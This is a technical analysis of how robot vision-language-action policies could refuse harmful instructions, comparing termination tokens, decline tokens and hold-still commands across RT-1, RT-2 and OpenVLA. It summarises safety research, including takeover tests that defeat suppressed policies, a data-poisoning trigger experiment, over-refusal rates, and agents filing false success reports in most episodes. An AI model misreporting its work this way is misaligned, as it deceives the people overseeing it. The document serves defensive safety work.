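A refusal may also come one or two steps late. If the policy terminates with probability 0.8 at each control step after a harmful instruction, software that counts only first-step terminations as refusals would record 20% of refusals as completed tasks. Counting any termination in the first three steps would catch 99.2% of refusals. But at human speed, three steps are between a quarter and half of a typical RT-1 task, and a robot could push a nearly closed drawer shut in that time.

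Some dangers appear only after the robot has started. A robot might open a drawer and find a child's hand in the way, or discover that the object it is moving is a battery. A policy trained to refuse only at the first step would have no training examples of stopping for these dangers. Liu and colleagues found a related weakness in continuous-action policies trained to suppress a forbidden task. Some of these policies did not turn on a stove when they controlled the robot from the start. But when another policy began the task and handed over control, they turned on the stove in nearly every episode after an early handover and in every episode after a later one. Even if a policy learned to stop partway through, the timing rule would classify the stop as task completion, and the robot might still be holding something.

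The timing of termination also can't distinguish refusal from inability. If someone asks for an orange and there is none on the counter, a developer might want the policy to terminate immediately. The planner should then look for an orange elsewhere, but if the policy terminated because the request was harmful, the planner should abandon the request.

Reusing the termination token could work with RT-1's existing control software if the only goal is to keep the arm still. But SayCan's loop has no way for the policy to report how each step ended, so a developer would have to add one if the planner also needs to detect refusals. The proposal would then lose much of its main advantage, since software that has to change anyway could be written to recognize a separate token.

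## The case for a separate token that means "declined"

A token reserved for refusal would signal to the planner both that the robot had not done the step and why. Researchers have tried this in chat models, and several projects have given robots or simulated agents a similar output.

### Refusal tokens in chat models

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, put a "refuse" token in front of every refusal in a chat model's training data and a "respond" token in front of every other answer. After training, the model outputs one of the two tokens before its answer, and the answer usually matches the token. If a user asks when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man", the model makes up a date after the respond token, but after the refuse token it explains that H. G. Wells wrote the book.

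The model assigns a probability to the refuse token, so developers can adjust how readily it refuses. For a prompt $x$ and a threshold $T$, the software outputs the refuse token whenever

$$p_\theta(\text{refuse} \mid x) > T.$$

Lowering the probability threshold for the "declined" token produces more refusals. Without this token, developers usually have to change the share of refusals in the training data and retrain the model.

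The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, an open model, on ordinary conversations, about 10,000 refusals and about 1,000 "contrast" examples, which are harmless requests that resemble ones the model should refuse. They then tested it on 1,000 requests it should refuse and 379 it should answer.

| Tokens used in training | F1 score | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
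| None | 0.918 | 99.2% | 18.2% |
| Refuse and respond | 0.940 | 99.5% | 13.3% |
| Five kinds of refuse token, and respond | 0.935 | 99.2% | 11.6% |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model answers a request it should refuse or refuses one it should answer. The model already refused nearly all unsafe requests without special tokens, so the main benefit was fewer mistaken refusals. The benefit varied by model. Llama 3.1 improved by a similar amount, but Mistral's F1 score rose only from 0.936 to 0.939, and its mistaken refusals increased from 12.1% to 14.5%.

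The five kinds of refuse token each stood for a different reason to refuse, such as a safety concern, an incomplete question or a request the model is unable to fulfil. Developers could adjust each one separately. When Jain and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.1 for two of the categories, refusals in those categories rose by about 5 and 8 percentage points, while mistaken refusals stayed at about 12%. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 for a single, general refuse token raised mistaken refusals from 13.3% to 22.8%.

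However, the model sometimes chose the wrong category. One category covered requests that treat the model as a person, such as asking for its opinion, but the model answered many of these with another category's token. Many of these requests were for stock tips or other financial advice, which the model could also have refused for safety reasons or because it lacked current information.

In a chat model, the refuse token makes a refusal likely but does not guarantee one. In the main test, the model output a single refuse token 1,048 times and answered the question anyway in 29 of those cases. It output the respond token 323 times and then refused in 46. A robot's software could make the decline token binding by ignoring any movement commands that follow it.

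A robot would also lack one of a chat model's safeguards, the ability to refuse in words. When the researchers switched off the refuse token in a second test, the model still refused 63.5% of unsafe prompts this way, down from 90.5%. A robot policy that outputs "continue" can follow it only with numbers that specify movement.

### Adding the token to RT-1 and RT-2

In RT-1, "decline" would be a fourth setting of the mode variable, alongside "arm", "base" and "terminate". The software would have to discard the movement values that come with it, as it must for "terminate".

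The amount of work depends on how many values the mode variable has. If it has 256, as the RT-1 paper suggests, 253 of them are spare and the network can stay as it is. If it has three, as the released training data suggest, the developer has to add a fourth output to the network and train it from scratch.

RT-2's termination flag resembles a refuse or respond token, because it comes first and determines whether the rest of the string matters. If 1 means "continue" and 0 means "terminate", 2 could mean "decline". A refusal in the kitchen scene would then read 2 128 128 128 128 128 128 127. In the PaLI-X version of RT-2, the developer would need no new token, because the number 2 already has one. Constrained decoding permits that token because it also represents a movement bin, so the decoder would need no change if the same set of tokens is valid at every position.

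The robot's software, however, was written for two flag values. If it stops when the flag is 0 and otherwise moves, it will treat a 2 as "continue" and carry out the seven numbers that follow. If it moves when the flag is 1 and otherwise stops, a 2 will end the episode, but the planner will record a completed step. Stopping on an unknown value is much safer, so the developer should check which rule the software follows before training the policy to output a 2.

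A developer could also choose a number that never represents a movement. PaLI-X has number tokens well beyond those the bins use, so 256, for example, could mean "decline". Constrained decoding would block that token until the developer added it to the permitted set.

Without this step, the decoder would choose only between "continue" and "terminate", even if the network gave "decline" a probability of 0.95. If "continue" was four times as likely as "terminate", a policy that had learned the refusal almost perfectly would still obey four times out of five.

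Ideally, the decoder would permit only three values at the flag position and 256 bins at each movement position. The policy could then never output "decline" in the middle of a movement, or a meaningless flag value such as 143.

### Adding the token to OpenVLA

OpenVLA's seven tokens all describe movement, so a developer first has to decide where to put a decline token. It could replace the first movement token or come before it as an eighth token, like RT-2's flag.

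Putting "decline" in place of the first movement token keeps the action at seven tokens, but the policy then has to choose among "decline" and 256 bins at once. Suppose it gives "decline" a probability of 0.30 and spreads the other 0.70 evenly over ten neighbouring bins. Each bin gets 0.07, so software that picks the most likely token would decline, even though the policy put 70% of its probability on moving. A threshold like the one in chat models would prevent this. So would an eighth token, because the policy would choose between "continue" and "decline" before choosing a bin, but the policy would have to generate one more token at every control step.

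The "declined" token could be one of the reserved Llama tokens that OpenVLA left unused. The greater danger is in the software that converts tokens back into movement. PyTorch's *VocabTailActionTokenizer* reproduces OpenVLA's method for this conversion. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, numbered from 0 to 31,999, and OpenVLA uses the last 256 for actions. It scales each movement to a value between −1 and 1, then maps −1 to token 31,999, 0 to token 31,872, and 1 to token 31,744.

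To convert token $t$ back, the software subtracts its number from 32,000, moves any result outside the valid range to the nearest end, and looks up the centre of that bin:

$$k = \mathrm{clip}_{[1,255]}(32000 - t), \qquad \hat a = -1 + \frac{2k-1}{255}.$$

If the decline token is number 32,001, just above the ordinary vocabulary, and nobody has updated the converter, subtracting gives −1. The software changes this to 1, which produces a scaled movement of about −0.996. In the RT-1 data, where the scaled range along the x axis runs from −0.233 to 0.181, this becomes a movement of about −0.232. The robot would therefore make almost the largest negative movement in that range at every control step in which the policy declined. A token from the ordinary text vocabulary, such as number 1,000, would produce a movement of about 0.180, near the other end of the range.

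The formula also leaves one action token spare. There are 256 tokens but only 255 bin centres, so tokens 31,744 and 31,745 produce the same movement. A developer could relabel every 31,744 in the demonstrations as 31,745 and use the freed token for "decline" without losing any movement. But unlike a reserved token, the freed token is one the trained model already associates with large movements, and an old converter would still convert it into a large movement.

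OpenVLA would need changes in five places:

| Part of the system | Necessary change | Result of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Output mask, if the developer uses constrained decoding | Permit the decline token at the first position | The policy can never decline |
| Fixed seven-token decoding | Stop generating after the decline token, and read eight tokens if the action has a flag | The software reads leftover or misplaced values as movement |
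| Conversion to movement | Check for the decline token before converting anything | The arm makes a movement near the limit of its range |
| Training loss | Include the decline token and leave out any movement tokens after it | The policy does not learn to decline, or learns arbitrary movements along with the refusal |
| Runtime handler | Keep the arm and gripper still, end the episode and report "declined" | The next camera image leads to a new action |

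Misplaced values could be hard to diagnose. If a developer adds a flag to the front of the action but the software still reads only seven tokens, it treats the flag as movement along the x axis, shifts every later value by one place, and drops the gripper value. The robot would move wrongly even when the instruction was harmless.

Training needs care too, because a new token starts without any learned meaning. *OpenVLA* recommends low-rank adaptation for users with limited hardware, which trains small additional matrices and freezes the original weights. A developer who uses this method must also make the new token's weights trainable, or the policy may never learn to produce it. Anyone who later adapts the policy to another robot should keep some refusals in the training data, since ordinary demonstrations alone would make the token less likely.

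The runtime handler turns the token into a refusal. It must act before any movement command reaches the arm, and the planner needs a rule to drop the whole request rather than reword the declined step.

### Robots and agents with a similar output

*RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds an "act" token and a "reject" token to the vocabulary of a vision-language model that guides a robot arm's separate movement policy. When the robot should act, the model writes a sentence such as "Sure, I will lift the red block" and then the "act" token, whose internal representation guides the movement policy. When the robot should reject the instruction, the model writes an apology and then the "reject" token, which the system converts into a vector of zeros to stop the movement.

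The movement policy outputs continuous actions, so the reject token is not part of an action string like RT-2's, and no software could mistake it for an action bin. However, Song and colleagues explain that the model needed extensive training to learn the two new tokens, so they gave the language model's loss 100 times the weight of the movement loss.

The training data contain 14,253 "defective" instructions. Some mention a colour, shape or object absent from the scene, and others ask for impossible motions or make no sense. Only 1,085 belong to the safety category, which covers risks to people, the environment and the robot itself. The same reject token is used for all of these cases.

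In the main test, the researchers gave the robot one defective instruction, followed by five ordinary tasks in unfamiliar wording, and counted how many of the five it completed in a row. The success rate excludes the defective instruction, so it measures how well the robot worked afterwards, not how often it rejected the instruction.

| System | Average tasks completed after a defective instruction | Average without one |
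|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o screens instructions for a movement policy | 1.30 | 1.42 |
| RationalVLA | 2.26 | 2.48 |

RationalVLA did much better overall, but the defective instruction reduced both averages by roughly the same proportion, 8% to 9%. Most of its lead therefore came from understanding unfamiliar wording, so the comparison gives little evidence that a trained token rejects instructions better than a separate screening model.

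*VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to RT-1's mode variable because its agents choose from a discrete set of actions, although they navigate through scanned buildings and do not control an arm. An agent can move to another viewpoint, stop and identify the target object, or output NOT-FOUND.

The training data consist of 2,362 pairs of instructions. Both instructions in a pair have the same building, starting point and target room. One asks for an object that is in the room, and the other for a plausible object that is not. A language model wrote the false version, and a vision model searched every view of the room to confirm that the object was absent. A manual check of 5% of the pairs found errors in fewer than 2%. An agent can't tell from the building alone which answer is right, so it has to compare the instruction with what it finds.

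The researchers added NOT-FOUND to the possible decisions of DUET, an existing navigation model that learns by imitation. They compared it with their own system, ROAM, which uses a trained navigator to reach the room and a language model to search it.

| Measure | DUET with NOT-FOUND | ROAM |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the right room | 53.8% | 58.6% |
| Reached the right room and made the right decision | 33.8% | 37.6% |
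| Objects in the room that came into view | 69.5% | 82.1% |
| Combined score for reaching, searching and deciding | 4.2% | 6.1% |

The combined score is low partly because it multiplies several measures. An episode scores zero if the agent misses the room or makes the wrong decision. Otherwise, the score depends on how much of the room the agent saw and how close its search path was in length to a reference path. The table reports the GPT-3.5 version of ROAM, which had the best combined score.

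Su and colleagues attribute premature NOT-FOUND decisions to the way agents learn from demonstrations. Many different routes through a room are reasonable, and nothing in a demonstration marks when the search is complete. A small departure from the demonstrated route also takes the agent into situations it has not seen in training, where errors build up and it may give up before it has enough evidence. A robot that learned to decline by imitation could also decline too early if it had to inspect a scene before deciding. If the danger were obvious from the instruction and first image, it could decide without a search.

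The researchers also examined cases in which ROAM output NOT-FOUND although the object was there. In 55.7% of them, the agent had failed to reach the right room. A robot could similarly output a decline token because it was confused, so a developer would have to check whether it was refusing harmful instructions or merely unfamiliar ones.

An agent's final output can also contain more detail. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose vision-language models as agents in simulated homes. To end an episode, an agent had to submit a report with one of eight statuses: "success", "fail", "on", "off", "open", "closed", "unsafe" or "invalid". The "unsafe" status is almost exactly what a refusing robot needs. But "unsafe" was not the correct answer in any of the 1,000 test episodes, and on tasks with a goal to achieve, the scoring treated it the same as "fail".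 The benchmark therefore lets agents report danger but doesn't test whether they do so properly.

Models do not always use a status they are offered. When RoboBrain2.5-4B had to report whether objects were on, off, open or closed, it reported only "success" or "fail" instead and scored zero. Other models used the right kind of status but without good reason. Claude Sonnet 4 submitted a false report in 69.9% of all episodes, and GPT-5.4 in 54.0%. For the ten models that Chen, Fang and colleagues studied most closely, between 65% and 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress.

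Their main score also required an agent to both complete the task and report it correctly, so an agent that accurately reported "fail" received zero, the same as one that never reported anything. A test of refusal would need to reward the correct decision not to act.

More recent models often recognize when they have failed. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ICLWorld*, had six general-purpose agents control a simulated two-armed robot through an on-screen panel. The panel had separate "Done" and "Give up" buttons, and an episode also ended if the agent reached a step limit. The limit ended at most 4% of any model's failed runs. In nearly all the others, the agent pressed one of the two buttons:

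| Model | Failed runs ending with "Done" | Failed runs ending with "Give up" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 24% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 26% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45% | 55% |
| Kimi K3 | 45% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 56% | 41% |

With only one button for ending an episode, a planner could not have distinguished any of these cases of giving up from completed tasks. The second button would have alerted it to about three quarters of GPT-6 Astra's failures, but to fewer than half of Claude Opus 5.5's. How informative a separate signal is depends on how well the model judges when to use it. "Give up" means "I can't do this", and none of these results concerns an agent that could do the task but chose not to.

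### Infeasible instructions and harmful ones

Most of the evidence from robots and simulated agents concerns infeasible instructions, and harmful ones may be a different problem, but some lessons apply to both. Agents can learn to use a separate output when the training data include instructions that call for it, and software can respond to that output differently from "done". Paired instructions for the same scene would be useful in both cases, as would a check for agents that decline because they are confused.

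The judgement is harder to transfer. A policy can detect that there is no cup on a table by finding a mismatch between the instruction and the image. "Place the 7up can on the lit burner" contains no such mismatch, because the can and the burner are both in view and within the arm's reach. A policy that had learned to reject only instructions naming absent objects would have no basis for rejecting this one. To reject it, the policy would need to predict what happens when a sealed can is heated.

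In the chat-model experiments, the models refused almost all of the harmful requests, but they judged text alone. A robot would often have to consider the request together with the scene, since putting a can on a burner is harmless when the stove is off and cold.

People also repeat the two kinds of instruction for different reasons. Someone who asks again for a missing cup may have just put it back on the table, so the robot should look again, but someone who repeats a harmful instruction may be searching for wording that the robot will accept. People gain little by tricking a robot into looking for a cup that isn't there, so tests with missing objects don't reveal much about how well a refusal would withstand attempts to get around it.

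These differences favour two tokens, one for "cannot" and one for "declined", like the separate categories in the chat-model experiments. The planner could then keep trying after "cannot" but not after "declined". The chat model sometimes produced the wrong category token, and a robot could make the same mistake. If it answered a harmful instruction with "cannot", the planner might look for another way to carry it out.

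## The case for refusing through ordinary movement commands

A decline token can signal to a planner that the robot will not carry out a step, but it does not specify what the arm should do. A chat model's refusal changes nothing in the room, whereas a robot that refuses while holding a wine bottle may keep holding it, lower it gently or drop it. On this view, a robot's refusal is a physical act, so the policy should learn what to do instead of the harmful task, such as holding still, keeping its grip or withdrawing.

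Existing movement tokens can express a refusal, so a developer would not need to change the tokenizer, the decoder or the conversion software. There would also be no risk of an old converter turning a refusal into a large movement. The policy keeps choosing actions throughout the episode, so it could respond to a danger that appears partway through.

The most detailed evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained policies to stop a forbidden task and hold still. They used OpenVLA-OFT, which predicts chunks of eight continuous actions, so their policies had no action tokens.

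### Testing a policy on a task already under way

If a test begins with the robot at rest and the policy stops early, the test doesn't show what the policy would have done later in the task. A chat model that normally refuses a harmful request may continue a harmful answer if someone supplies the opening words. Liu and colleagues used a takeover test to look for the same weakness in robots. The original policy begins a task, and partway through, the researchers hand control to a policy trained not to do that task.

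The experiment used eleven tasks from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks. Every edited policy took over from the same set of saved states. An early takeover came ten control steps after the first command to close the gripper, and a mid-task takeover came halfway between that point and completion.

The forbidden tasks were ordinary, such as putting a bottle on a rack, turning on a stove or placing ketchup in a basket. Each edit ruled out one task, and nothing in the training data marked that task as harmful. The experiments therefore test whether a policy can stop a task its developer has ruled out, but not whether it could recognize a harmful one.

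The researchers also counted physical incidents, mainly dropped objects. They counted an object as dropped if it stayed more than 10 cm below its height at takeover for two recorded steps in a row while touching neither the gripper nor its destination.

### How the hold targets are built

The researchers call their method State-Aware Fallback Imitation, or SAFI. It takes demonstrations of the forbidden task, keeps the images and the instruction, and replaces the demonstrated movements with a hold. Let $A_{k,j}$ be value $j$ of action $k$ in a demonstrated chunk, where values 1 to 6 move the arm and value 7 sets the gripper. The new target is

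$$\bar A_{k,j} = \begin{cases} h_j & \text{for } j = 1,\dots,6, \\ A_{1,7} & \text{for } j = 7, \end{cases} \qquad h_j = -\,\frac{q_{99,j} + q_{01,j}}{q_{99,j} - q_{01,j}}.$$

Here $h_j$ is the scaled value that corresponds to no movement, and $q_{01,j}$ and $q_{99,j}$ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of movement $j$ in the training data. The formula is necessary because zero movement is not always in the middle of the range. If the percentiles are −0.2 and 0.6, for example, no movement has a scaled value of −0.5.

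The gripper repeats the first command in the chunk. If the demonstrator was holding the bottle when the chunk began and let go four steps later, the target keeps the gripper closed throughout. The rule does not remove every release from the training data, because a chunk that begins at the moment of release still has an open gripper as its target.

The policy learns these targets together with ordinary demonstrations of the tasks it should keep. If $\hat A$ is the policy's predicted chunk and $\ell$ is the average absolute difference between two chunks, the loss is

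$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forbidden}}\,\ell(\hat A, \bar A) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{retained}}\,\ell(\hat A, A).$$

The first term teaches the policy to hold during the forbidden task, and the second teaches it to keep performing the other tasks. Training took 300 updates, or about 12 minutes for each forbidden task.

### Results after takeover

Liu and colleagues compared SAFI with six other ways to suppress a task. One was adapted from *VLA-Forget* (2026), a method for removing unwanted behaviour that was designed for OpenVLA-style action tokens. The table weights the three groups of LIBERO tasks equally.

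| Method | Forbidden task completed from the start | Forbidden task completed after takeover | Physical incidents after takeover | Other tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 98.1% | 99.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
| Gradient ascent: increase error on the forbidden task | 1.1% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 0.0% |
| Gradient difference: the same, plus practice on other tasks | 0.0% | 11.7% | 27.5% | 40.4% |
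| NPO-RT: penalize forbidden actions, plus practice on other tasks | 1.5% | 31.9% | 19.9% | 95.9% |
| RMU: disrupt the model's internal features on the forbidden task | 39.9% | 50.6% | 14.4% | 97.5% |
| Refusal fine-tuning: return the arm to its home position | 0.2% | 11.6% | 4.1% | 87.8% |
| VLA-Forget, adapted to continuous actions | 0.4% | 30.9% | 20.3% | 72.9% |
| SAFI: hold still | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 94.6% |

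NPO-RT would have looked excellent in an ordinary test, because it almost never completed the forbidden task when it started from the beginning, and it performed the other tasks as well as the original policy. But after takeover, it completed the forbidden task in nearly a third of episodes and dropped the bottle in some others.

Gradient ascent stopped most forbidden tasks by ruining the policy, which could no longer do any of the other tasks. In every takeover episode, the policy's arm commands repeatedly reached the controller's limits. Gradient difference was almost as erratic. Neither method gives the policy a specific alternative to the forbidden movement.

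Refusal fine-tuning does give one, and most of its failures came from two tasks. The fine-tuned model turned on the stove in 97.5% of early takeovers and in all mid-task ones, and it had physical incidents in 65% of mid-task takeovers with the bottle. All of its stove training examples stopped before the robot touched the stove, which may explain why it could not stop later.

The original policy's 12.1% incident rate needs careful interpretation because most incidents happened while the robot was successfully putting groceries in a basket, and letting an item fall into the basket could count as a drop. SAFI's rate of zero is easier to interpret, since its policies usually kept hold of the object. At the end of the episode, the object had moved an average of 3.1 cm from its position at takeover, and the gripper was still touching it in 97.3% of episodes.

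The researchers then removed each part of the loss in turn, on the eight tasks that involve placing a bowl on a plate or an item in a basket. Without the hold targets, the policy completed the forbidden task after 99.7% of takeovers with bowls and 100% of takeovers with groceries. Without the retained tasks, the policy learned to hold still whatever the instruction was, so it almost never completed the forbidden task and never completed any other task.

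For a termination or decline token, the most important comparison is between hold examples taken from different parts of the task. When Liu and colleagues used only examples from before the gripper first closed, the policy still stopped the forbidden task from the start, but after takeover it completed 100% of the bowl tasks and 98.7% of the grocery tasks. When they spread the same number of examples over the whole task, both figures fell to 0.6%.

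Training RT-2 to terminate or decline only at the first control step would leave a similar gap. The developer would also need images from later in the task, paired with the token as the correct answer.

SAFI also worked when the cue was in the scene rather than the instruction. In one experiment, poisoned training data had taught a policy to move a particular box to a forbidden area whenever the box was present, regardless of the instruction. The policy moved it there in 87.5% of takeovers before the edit and in none afterwards. Several other methods also stopped this behaviour completely, but most caused physical incidents.

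These results come from simulation, with one training run for each edit. The researchers also chose only tasks that a scripted hold could stop without an incident, so the zero incident rate does not cover situations where holding still is dangerous.

### Why policies continue a task they should stop

A moving robot can fail to stop when told to, even after training on that exact command. *DeRail* (2026), a study of instructions that change during a task, describes a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on 100 short examples of the instruction "remain still". The researchers let it begin an ordinary task and then switched to that instruction. After 100 more control steps, the gripper was on average 23 cm from its position at the switch, and it had moved at least 10 cm in all 50 trials.

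The training examples probably explain much of the difference from SAFI. *DeRail* trained the robot to remain still only when its gripper was open. SAFI's examples showed the forbidden task at every stage, including when the robot was already holding something.

Another *DeRail* experiment helps explain why the stage matters. When OpenVLA-OFT received the instruction "remain still" with its gripper already approaching a bowl, it lifted the bowl in all 20 trials. It still lifted the bowl in 17 of 20 trials when the researchers masked everything in the images except the robot and the bowl. When they froze the camera images at the start of the task, so that the gripper no longer appeared close to the bowl, the policy never lifted it. In ordinary demonstrations, a gripper near a bowl nearly always goes on to grasp it, and the policy had apparently learned to continue that movement regardless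 of the instruction.

A token might be less vulnerable to this problem. *DeRail* also traced the effect of four different instructions through π0.5, a continuous-action policy with a language model and a separate network for generating movement. Late in the approach to a bottle, the language model still distinguished the instructions 90% to 95% as strongly as it had earlier, while the movement network distinguished them only 16% to 19% as strongly. RT-2's language model generates the termination flag directly, so the flag might stay more responsive to the instruction than the movement does. However, these measurements compare ordinary tasks in a few robot states, and nobody appears to have tested a termination flag this way.

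The policy must also keep checking for danger during a task, because teaching it to hold still partway through would not help if it checked only at the start. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave harmful instructions to general-purpose language models that controlled a physical two-armed robot. Only 12 of the models' 214 safety refusals came partway through a task. In 11 of those 12, the sign of danger was already legible in the first camera image.

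### Writing the hold as seven OpenVLA tokens

The same hold target can be written in OpenVLA's existing vocabulary. If every arm movement has a range centred on zero, all six arm values in the target scale to 0, which PyTorch's tokenizer converts to token 31,872.

The gripper value usually skips the scaling step. The user typoverflow, in *libero_goal_mj332*, a public conversion of LIBERO demonstrations, labels a closed gripper 0 and an open one 1. With those labels, a closed gripper is also token 31,872, and an open gripper is token 31,744. The two holds are therefore:

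| Robot state | Six arm tokens | Gripper token |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a bottle | 31872 31872 31872 31872 31872 31872 | 31872 |
| Gripper open and empty | 31872 31872 31872 31872 31872 31872 | 31744 |

A mistake in the last token alone would release the bottle. PyTorch's converter can also round the gripper value to fully open or fully closed, with a default cut-off of 0. The closed label here is also 0, so a developer should move the cut-off to 0.5.

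The middle token, 31,872, is safe only if the middle of the movement range means no movement, and real ranges are often lopsided. In the RT-1 data, the scaled range along the x axis runs from −0.233 to 0.181, so the formula for $h_j$ gives about 0.126, which is token 31,856. Token 31,872 would move the arm by about −0.026 at every control step. Over the 180 steps of a 30-second hold, this would add up to about −4.7 in the dataset's units, or 20 times the lower limit of the range.

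A developer would train OpenVLA on these targets with its ordinary cross-entropy loss, using the hold tokens as the correct answer. The vocabulary and decoder would stay the same, and the hold would be exact apart from a small rounding error. It is unclear whether the policy would learn to hold as well as OpenVLA-OFT did.

### Dividing the work between a token and a controller

A termination or decline token indicates that the policy has finished choosing actions. If the gripper is holding a bottle at that point, another program has to determine what happens to the bottle.

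Supporters of a token can reply that this is a sensible division of work. The policy decides whether to refuse, and a simple program keeps the arm still and repeats the last gripper command. The program needs no training, and its output does not depend on the camera images.

A scripted hold is also steadier than a learned one. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the held object moved 0.6 to 2.4 cm on average under the scripted hold, depending on the type of task and time of takeover, compared with 1.5 to 4.8 cm under SAFI. The difference mattered most for a bowl that stood between a plate and a small dish. After a mid-task takeover, the scripted hold never put the bowl on the plate, but SAFI did so in 27.5% of episodes within 220 actions, and in 37.5% when the researchers let the episodes run to 440.

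Jang and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained continuous-action policies to stay still unless the instruction named a task. In 1,800 episodes with three kinds of meaningless or empty instruction, the policies never completed a task and rarely touched anything, but small movements accumulated. In one training run, the arm stayed within 5 cm in at least 87.5% of episodes under each kind of instruction. In two other runs with the same settings, the lowest rates were 1% and 25%. A scripted hold, by contrast, kept the arm within a few millimetres over 300 control steps.

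Their script also opened the gripper, which was harmless because the script took control before the robot had picked anything up. If a policy declined while the robot was carrying a bottle, the same script would make the robot drop it, so even a simple command to hold still has to account for what the robot is doing.

Holding still can be dangerous. If a robot declines to heat a sealed can after moving it over a lit burner, holding still keeps the can in the heat. A robot pressing on someone's hand should move away, and one pouring a chemical should tip the bottle upright. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an unstable object or an interaction already under way may call for controlled movement, such as putting the object down or withdrawing from contact.

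A separate controller can handle some of these cases. In *SafeLoop*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate how likely a collision or a dropped object is and how soon it might happen. A small controller then lets the policy continue, saves the current position as a safe point or moves the arm back to a recent safe point. Across 24 LIBERO tasks and three tasks on a real robot, the system reduced hazards by roughly 70% while preserving task success.

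*SafeLoop* is designed for accidents during permitted tasks, so it queries the policy for another action after a retreat. If the instruction were harmful, the policy could then try again to carry it out. A developer could keep the retreat but end the episode afterwards.

The policy could also carry out the retreat itself before outputting a token. For example, it could spend several control steps moving the can away from the burner and setting it down, then output "decline". This would need training examples of both the safe movement and the moment it is complete. The robot would also not report the refusal until it had finished moving, unless the software had another way to send the report.

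### What a motionless arm cannot report

If the robot refuses through movement alone and stops with the can in its gripper, a person in the kitchen may think it has finished, is waiting for something or has jammed. In RT-2's format, each command to hold still would also carry the "continue" flag, so the robot's software would treat the episode as still in progress.

A planner that takes back control after a fixed interval might resend the instruction or move on to the next step. Software that treats a lack of movement as completion, as *ReViP* did when it studied early stopping, would record the refused task as finished. A person who thought the robot had crashed might restart it with the can still over the burner, which would put the policy in much the same position as a takeover would.

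The log would also not show whether the robot had refused, because it would contain only valid movement commands. Software could flag a long run of holds, but it could not distinguish a refusal from a policy that had frozen by mistake.

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a refusal must come with reasons. Building a machine that merely fails to comply is easy, they write: "just make a machine to not respond to user requests". They would let users override a refusal made for the user's own safety, but not one that protects other people nearby. If the robot can't do the task at all, an override would achieve nothing. A user who sees only a motionless arm can't tell which of these reasons applies.

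A robot that can speak can also offer an alternative. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a scenario in which a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate heavier than its rated capacity. In one version of the refusal, the robot says it cannot lift the crate safely but can bring a dolly. A robot limited to movement could fetch the dolly but could not explain why it had left the crate behind.

A developer could designate a gesture, such as turning the gripper from side to side, to mean refusal. A person who knew the gesture might understand it, but the planner would need software to recognize it. The robot might also have to perform it while holding a knife or an open bottle. A separate decline message would reach the planner without requiring the arm to move.

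## What actions cut into bins can and cannot express

A robot that refuses by terminating needs an action slot for ending the episode. One that declines needs a value that means refusal, and one that holds still needs tokens that keep the arm in place. Actions made of bins support some of these responses better than others, because almost every slot describes movement.

### Position gives a token its meaning

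A bin number specifies only how far along a range a value lies, and the slot it fills determines the range and unit. If the first movement slot covers 50 mm in either direction and a rotation slot covers 30 degrees in either direction, bin 143 moves the gripper about 6 mm in the movement slot and turns it about 3.6 degrees in the rotation slot.

Every value in a movement slot converts into a movement, so none is left over to mean "no". In practice, though, some values go unused. Yi and colleagues examined 1.4 million action values from real two-armed robots and found that 290 of the 512 bins never occurred, all of them towards the two ends of the range. A developer could assign a refusal to one of these bins, but as with OpenVLA's spare token, old software would turn it into a large movement.

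The gripper slot has even more unused values, 254 of 256 if the demonstrations label the gripper only as open or closed. But an intermediate value still sets the gripper partly open. OpenVLA also produces the gripper token last, so the policy would have produced six movement tokens before it could signal a refusal.

RT-2's termination slot avoids both problems because its values do not describe a distance or an angle, and it comes first.

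### Finding the bin for zero

A hold has no symbol of its own either. The policy has to output one token for each arm dimension, and each token must be the bin that contains zero. If a range from $\ell$ to $u$ has $N$ bins of width $\Delta = (u-\ell)/N$, that bin and the movement it produces are

$$k_0 = \left\lfloor \frac{-\ell}{\Delta} \right\rfloor, \qquad e = \ell + \left(k_0 + \tfrac12\right)\Delta, \qquad |e| \le \frac{\Delta}{2}.$$

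The software returns the centre of the bin, so the robot moves by $e$ at every control step of the hold. The movement $e$ is zero only if a bin is centred on zero.

With 256 bins and a range centred on zero, no bin represents zero movement exactly. Zero falls on the boundary between bins 127 and 128, and both move the arm by half a bin width. An odd number of bins over the same range would put a bin centre exactly at zero. OpenVLA's converter has 255 bin centres, so it can represent holding still exactly if the range is centred on zero, but usually not if it isn't.

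| Range of movement per step | Bins | Width of a bin | Movement at each step of a hold | Drift after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 to 50 mm | 256 | 0.391 mm | 0.195 mm | 59 mm |
| −50 to 50 mm | 255 | 0.392 mm | 0 | 0 |
| −26 to 40 mm | 256 | 0.258 mm | −0.090 mm | −27 mm |
| −26 to 40 mm | 255 | 0.259 mm | 0.012 mm | 3.5 mm |

At OpenVLA's usual rate, 300 steps take about 50 seconds. The drift in the last row is small only because zero happens to lie close to a bin centre. With a slightly different range of the same width, zero could lie up to 0.13 mm from the nearest centre, and the arm could drift about 39 mm. A test that ignored movements under 5 cm would still record the arm as motionless.

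The choice of range matters more than the number of bins. If the bins cover the full range of RT-1's movements along the x axis, as in RT-2, the arm could move by up to 2.9 of the dataset's units over 300 steps of holding. The narrower percentile range in *OpenVLA* reduces the worst case to about 0.24 units, which makes holds steadier as well as control finer.

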